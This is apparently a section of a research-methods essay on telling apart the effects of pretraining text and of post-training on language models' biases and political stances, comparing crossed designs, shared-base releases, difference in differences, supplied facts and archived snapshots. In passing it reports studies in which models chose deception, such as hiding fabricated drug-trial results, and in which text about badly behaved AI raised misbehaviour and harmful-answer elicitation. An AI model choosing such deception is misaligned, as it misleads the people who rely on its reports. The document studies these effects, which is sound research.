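*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports a crossed experiment on cognitive biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number in the question. The researchers chose two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose biases had changed in different ways during fine-tuning. For valid arguments, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable had gone from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo and from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5, on a scale from −1 to 1.

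The researchers fine-tuned two base models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, a method they call cross-tuning. They ran every combination with three random seeds and compared the models' scores across 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar scores than models with the same instruction data. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

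They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The experiment supports this for the models they tested, but "pretraining" here covers everything that distinguishes OLMo from T5, including size and architecture. Successive releases from one developer are usually much more alike, so a new corpus would probably have a smaller effect. The researchers also fine-tuned both models with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights. They checked that it came close to full fine-tuning, but any remaining difference could make the instruction data look less influential.

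In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, the fine-tuning data has a large effect on stances. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two studies measured different things. A dataset full of refusals can directly teach a model to stay neutral on immigration, whereas few instruction examples teach it to be misled by an irrelevant number.

Pretraining the same model on different corpora would isolate the effect of the text. Itzhak and colleagues considered this design but called it costly and unrealistic, though another team carried it out within about a year.

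### Values in the pretraining text

Bhatia and colleagues leave separating the effects of pretraining and post-training to future work and refer readers to a blog post, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining: Alignment from Token Zero* (Minder, Moskvoretskii, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues later tested larger models in a full study, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026).

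The researchers tested whether a model adopts values more firmly if it encounters them throughout pretraining. They wrote a constitution with 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. Another language model wrote first-person comments on about 10 percent of the documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens, judging each document by the constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the training text.

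The team trained five models with 3 billion parameters each. One was trained on the unchanged corpus, and another on a version without the documents a classifier had marked as harmful. The other three had the comments in their training data throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, or both. All five then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

To test the models' values, Minder and colleagues used dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, the system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. The model that had seen comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option, such as deception, 18 percentage points less often than the model trained on the unchanged corpus. It also ranked truthfulness and justice as its most important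 values, while the models without early comments favored learning and creativity. Because all the models had the same post-training, the difference must come from the pretraining data or from chance.

Seeing the comments only in the final stage of training did not improve a model's choices in these dilemmas, although the comments were exactly the same. So the effect of a text can depend on when in training the model sees it. This supports the suspicion that stances change less when a developer updates an old base model with recent text than when it trains a new model from scratch. A crossed design should therefore also keep the order of the training text the same.

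### The same pretraining data under different post-training

Minder and colleagues then varied the post-training too, which made their experiment a crossed design. In the standard version of the fine-tuning data, the model that had written the pretraining comments also wrote the assistant's answers, guided by the same constitution. In the alternative version, the prompts were the same but the answers came from the original public datasets. The researchers calculated

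[S(comments, matched) − S(comments, original)] − [S(plain, matched) − S(plain, original)]

where S is the score of a model with the given pretraining text and fine-tuning answers. This is the interaction from the carbon tax example.

The interaction was clearly positive on the dilemmas, where the comments made the model's choices safer only if the fine-tuning answers matched them. It was much smaller on a multiple-choice test about the constitution.

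Whether the pretraining data seems to matter in the dilemmas therefore depends on which post-training the researcher holds fixed. A researcher would report a large effect of the data when using matched answers, but little or none when using the original answers. Minder and colleagues write that pretraining determines value alignment, because the early comments helped whether safety examples made up none or 60 percent of the fine-tuning data. But all those mixtures used matched answers, and their own crossed experiment shows that the conclusion doesn't extend to every post-training recipe.

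The result also shows a weakness of averaging over both orders. If neither the comments nor the matched answers had any effect alone, but together they made the model's choices 18 points safer, averaging would attribute nine points to each. The averages would not show that the effect requires both, so a study should also report all four scores.

*Alignment Pretraining* describes another experiment, in which models with 6.9 billion parameters were trained on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. More text about badly behaved AI led to more bad behavior by the models. According to *Helpfulness Hurts*, text about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent, but post-training weakened the effect.

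Minder and colleagues also removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution and checked whether the finished assistant still cited it. The model with early comments did so at 21 percent of its usual rate on average, while the model without comments never did. Someone studying models' stances on immigration could likewise remove every example about immigration from the post-training data. If assistants trained on older and newer text still gave different answers on the subject, those examples couldn't be responsible.

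### How far these results reach

The five models come from only three separate pretraining runs, because two of the models with comments branched off from other models just before the final stage. One of them continued from the model with early comments, so the similar results of these two models do little to rule out chance. The researchers acknowledge that their findings hold for one random seed.

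The models were also too small for an ordinary questionnaire. They often hedged or refused when they could answer freely, so Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options instead. On the constitution test, the models picked the letter listed first about 95 percent of the time, regardless of content. The researchers presented each question in four orders to cancel out this bias.

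The blog post and the full study report different effects from changing the marker that introduces the assistant's answers. In the blog post, which tested a model with 1.7 billion weights, the comments reduced the success of attempts to elicit harmful answers by 63 percent, but this benefit disappeared when post-training used a different marker. In the full study, matching the marker had only a small effect. The evaluations and the model sizes both differed, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible. An interaction found in one small model isn't enough to predict what will happen in another.

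A crossed experiment on old and new text would be feasible at this scale. According to Minder and colleagues, pretraining the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 790 GPU-hours, and pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens took 6,300. Pretraining three small base models for each of two text periods would take 4,740 GPU-hours, less than pretraining one larger model. But the effect may not show up in small models. Early comments improved choices in the dilemmas by only about 2 points in the smaller model, compared with 18 in the larger one.

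The size of the effect is weak evidence about the effect of newer text in general, because the researchers designed the comments to teach values, which is not the purpose of ordinary writing from the past two years. Vintage models or the finance models with yearly cutoffs would be better starting points for studying newer text, as long as each one went through at least two post-training recipes.

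### Releases with the same base model or cutoff

Outsiders can get closest to a crossed design by comparing two releases built on the same base model, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1. This gives one row of the table, where the pretraining text is fixed and the post-training changes. The method assumes the developer did no further pretraining for either release. Where the weights are public, researchers can compare them directly, because fine-tuning usually changes weights much less than training from scratch does. Even if the assumption holds, the same change in post-training might have a different effect on another base model.

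When a developer publishes two base models with different cutoffs, a researcher can fill one column of the table by giving both the same fine-tuning. The difference between the resulting assistants is then an effect of pretraining. This comparison can mislead, because a researcher who had used only the original answers to Minder and colleagues' dilemmas would have found little effect of the comments. It is safer to repeat the comparison with a second fine-tuning dataset that has a different political character. WildChat and Alpaca would be a good pair, because WildChat mostly teaches neutrality on contested topics and Alpaca mostly teaches support.

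For closed models, the nearest substitute is to compare two releases with the same stated training cutoff, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. This comparison assumes that pretraining was otherwise the same, so it fails if the developer selected the text differently or trained on it for longer.

### Difference in differences

Questions where public opinion stayed the same between two training cutoffs can serve as controls for questions where it changed. Subtracting the change in a model's answers to the first group from the change in its answers to the second removes any effect that both groups share, such as the effect of a general change in post-training. Economists call this a *difference in differences*.

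In the invented example below, the public became less liberal on the first group of questions. The figures are the share of liberal answers.

| Questions | Old release | New release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion became less liberal | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Opinion stayed flat | 0.78 | 0.71 | −0.07 |
| Difference | | | −0.03 |

A change of 0.07 also appears in the second group, where the public didn't change its mind, so revised post-training is a more likely cause of that part of the 0.10. The remaining 0.03 is the estimated effect of newer text. Without the second group, all of the 0.10 might look like an effect of the public's change of mind.

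The calculation assumes that the answers in both groups would have changed equally if the text had stayed the same. This is doubtful, because a developer is most likely to revise its rules on subjects that have been in the news, where opinion often moves too. The estimate would then include some of the effect of post-training. It could also leave out part of the text's effect. If newer text about one subject makes a model generally less liberal, the answers on the flat subjects will change as well, and the calculation will subtract that change.

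A pair of releases with the same cutoff can test the main assumption, that changes in post-training affect both groups of questions equally. If Opus 4.7 and 4.8 answer the same two groups, the difference in differences should be close to zero, because neither model's training data includes later text than the other's. A result of −0.02 would show that changes in post-training can affect the groups differently, and an estimate of −0.03 for another pair would no longer be good evidence that new text had an effect. The check isn't conclusive, since the developer may have revised different rules in each release.

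The test is stronger if it includes questions on which public opinion moved in opposite political directions. Between 2021 and 2024, for example, Americans became less accepting of same-sex relations but more supportive of abortion for any reason. Newer text should shift a model's answers in the same directions as public opinion, while post-training that makes the model more conservative in general would make both answers more conservative.

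Even a well-designed version of this test needs a lot of questions. Suppose that the change varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.125. With 20 questions in each group, the standard error of the difference is

0.125 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.04

which is larger than the effect in the example. A study would need about 270 questions per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03. There aren't that many survey questions with a well-measured change in opinion over a year or two. The method is therefore better suited to large effects, such as those that might follow a war or a new technology.

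In their study of the 2024 election, Cen and colleagues also asked models 32 unrelated questions every week, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine. If only the election answers change, the developer has probably adjusted something specific to elections. If both sets change, a general update is more likely. The design compares the timing of changes in deployed models, so it can't separate the effect of new training text from that of post-training within a new release, but unrelated questions would also help distinguish specific changes from general ones there.

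### Supplying the newer facts

If a new release answers differently because its training data covers recent events, giving the old release information about those events should make it answer like the new one. Researchers can test this without access to either model's training by including in the old release's prompt a summary of relevant facts from after its cutoff.

The comparison requires answers from both releases with the summary, without it, and with a control text of the same length that contains no new facts. The control is necessary because any added text can change the answers, as it did for Gemini on the Swiss referenda. The next table gives invented shares of answers that support a city's new congestion charge. In this example, the newer facts are studies that found little effect on traffic.

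| Text added to the prompt | Old release | New release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Control text | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Newer studies | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

The studies reduce the gap from 0.13 to 0.05, so they account for about 60 percent of it. They hardly affect the new release, which makes sense if it had already learned of them in training. If the new release had moved as much as the old one, it probably wouldn't have learned of the studies in training, and they couldn't have explained its original answer. Asking both releases factual questions about the studies would help confirm that the new one had already learned of them.

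The test assumes that a model reacts to a fact in its prompt as it would if it had learned the fact in training. But it may react more strongly to the prompt, as GPT-4o apparently did when it forecast public opinion. Developers train assistants to use what the user gives them, and a user who supplies three critical studies seems to expect a critical answer. To limit this problem, the summary should include findings from both sides, and someone who hasn't seen the models' answers should write it.

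The test can also miss effects of newer text. Pretraining exposes a model to thousands of articles that differ in tone and in what they treat as normal, and a one-page summary of facts can't reproduce that. If the old release's stance doesn't change, the facts in the summary probably didn't cause the difference between releases, but a change in attitudes in the training text could have. If the old release's stance does change, newer information could have caused the difference, but so could revised post-training.

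Cen and colleagues ran something close to this test when they put the same questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro with and without web search. But the models with search also used a separate template that let them search and reason in several steps, and they ran at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0, so part of any difference may come from the setup. A supplied summary is easier to control because both releases get exactly the same text.

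### Archived snapshots and the loss of retired models

All these comparisons are more reliable if researchers alternate between the old and new snapshots, use identical prompts and settings, and repeat the runs to measure how much each snapshot's answers vary by chance. If intermediate releases are available, researchers can also find which one introduced the change and whether its training cutoff moved.

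This method assumes that each snapshot still behaves as it did at release, but snapshots can change, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did under a fixed identifier. Repeating some prompts from an earlier round can reveal such a change. Even if the snapshots are stable, comparing them shows only the total change (−0.07 in the carbon tax example), so researchers still need one of the other designs to explain it.

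Developers eventually retire old snapshots, and most of these designs then stop working. Researchers can still use saved answers to repeat a comparison on the original questions, as with Grok 3 in Timoneda's study, but they can't learn how Grok 3 would have answered a reworded question or reacted to a summary of newer facts. A difference in differences is possible only if someone asked the right comparison questions before the developer retired the model. A second team can reanalyze the saved answers but can't collect new ones, so strict independent replication is impossible.

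Cen and colleagues covered many topics partly because nobody can go back later and record how a model behaved. Their costs suggest that testing every model this way before its retirement would be cheap. They spent about $45,000, including credits from OpenAI and Google, on some 105 rounds of questions to 12 models, or roughly $35 for one model to answer more than 12,000 prompts. However, the answers were short, and newer reasoning models would cost more. A final round should include subjects on which opinion has been stable, several wordings of each question, and prompts with recent facts. Researchers should save the full answers and settings as well as the scores.

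Models with public weights don't have this problem as long as someone keeps a copy. The archive needs to include the base model, the chat template and the software settings, or later researchers may get different answers from the same weights.

### What developers would have to release

The easiest useful disclosure would be for developers to state with each release whether it uses the same base model as its predecessor. If it does, outsiders could treat the two versions as a shared-base comparison without having to guess from the training-data cutoff whether the base changed. Developers could also state whether they trained a new base model from scratch or continued training an old one, and what share of the training text is new.

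A developer could complete the crossed design by building only two more models, the old base model with the new post-training and the new base model with the old post-training. It already has both base models, so it would not have to repeat pretraining, which took up most of the training time for Olmo 3. Some old post-training recipes may need changes to run on a new base model, for example because the two base models use different tokens, and the developer would have to report those changes.

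For each subject, the company could publish each of the four models' average stance and answer rate, and the number of training runs, without publishing the extra models' weights. Outsiders would then have to trust the results, so it would help if an independent group chose the questions and kept them secret until the models were ready. Letting outside researchers question the four models directly would provide stronger evidence.

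Full replication requires the base models, the post-training data and the training code. Minder and colleagues published all of these for their own models, along with pretraining checkpoints, so anyone could test how their comments affected answers about abortion or immigration. For commercial models, permanent research access to retired snapshots would not allow full replication, but it would let outsiders keep using most of the designs available to them.

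### The designs compared

| Design | Access needed | What it holds fixed | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed design | Both base models and both post-training recipes | Text or post-training, in turn | Age of the text with its filtering and synthetic content; chance, if there are few training runs |
| Two base models, same fine-tuning | Both base models | Post-training | Age of the text with its selection, and with model size if that differs; effects that appear only under another recipe |
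| Releases that share a base model | Both assistants and proof of the shared base | Pretraining text | Stages of post-training with each other; says nothing about newer text |
| Releases with the same cutoff | Both assistants and their stated cutoffs | Latest date of the text | Post-training with filtering, source mix and model size |
| Difference in differences | Both assistants, or saved answers to both groups of questions | Changes that affect all subjects equally | Newer text with rules revised for subjects in the news |
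| Supplied facts | Both assistants, still available | Each model's weights | Learning a fact with reading it in the prompt; changes in attitude with everything else |
| Repeated runs on archived snapshots | Both snapshots, still available | Questions, settings and date of testing | Text with post-training and model size; changes in the serving layer |
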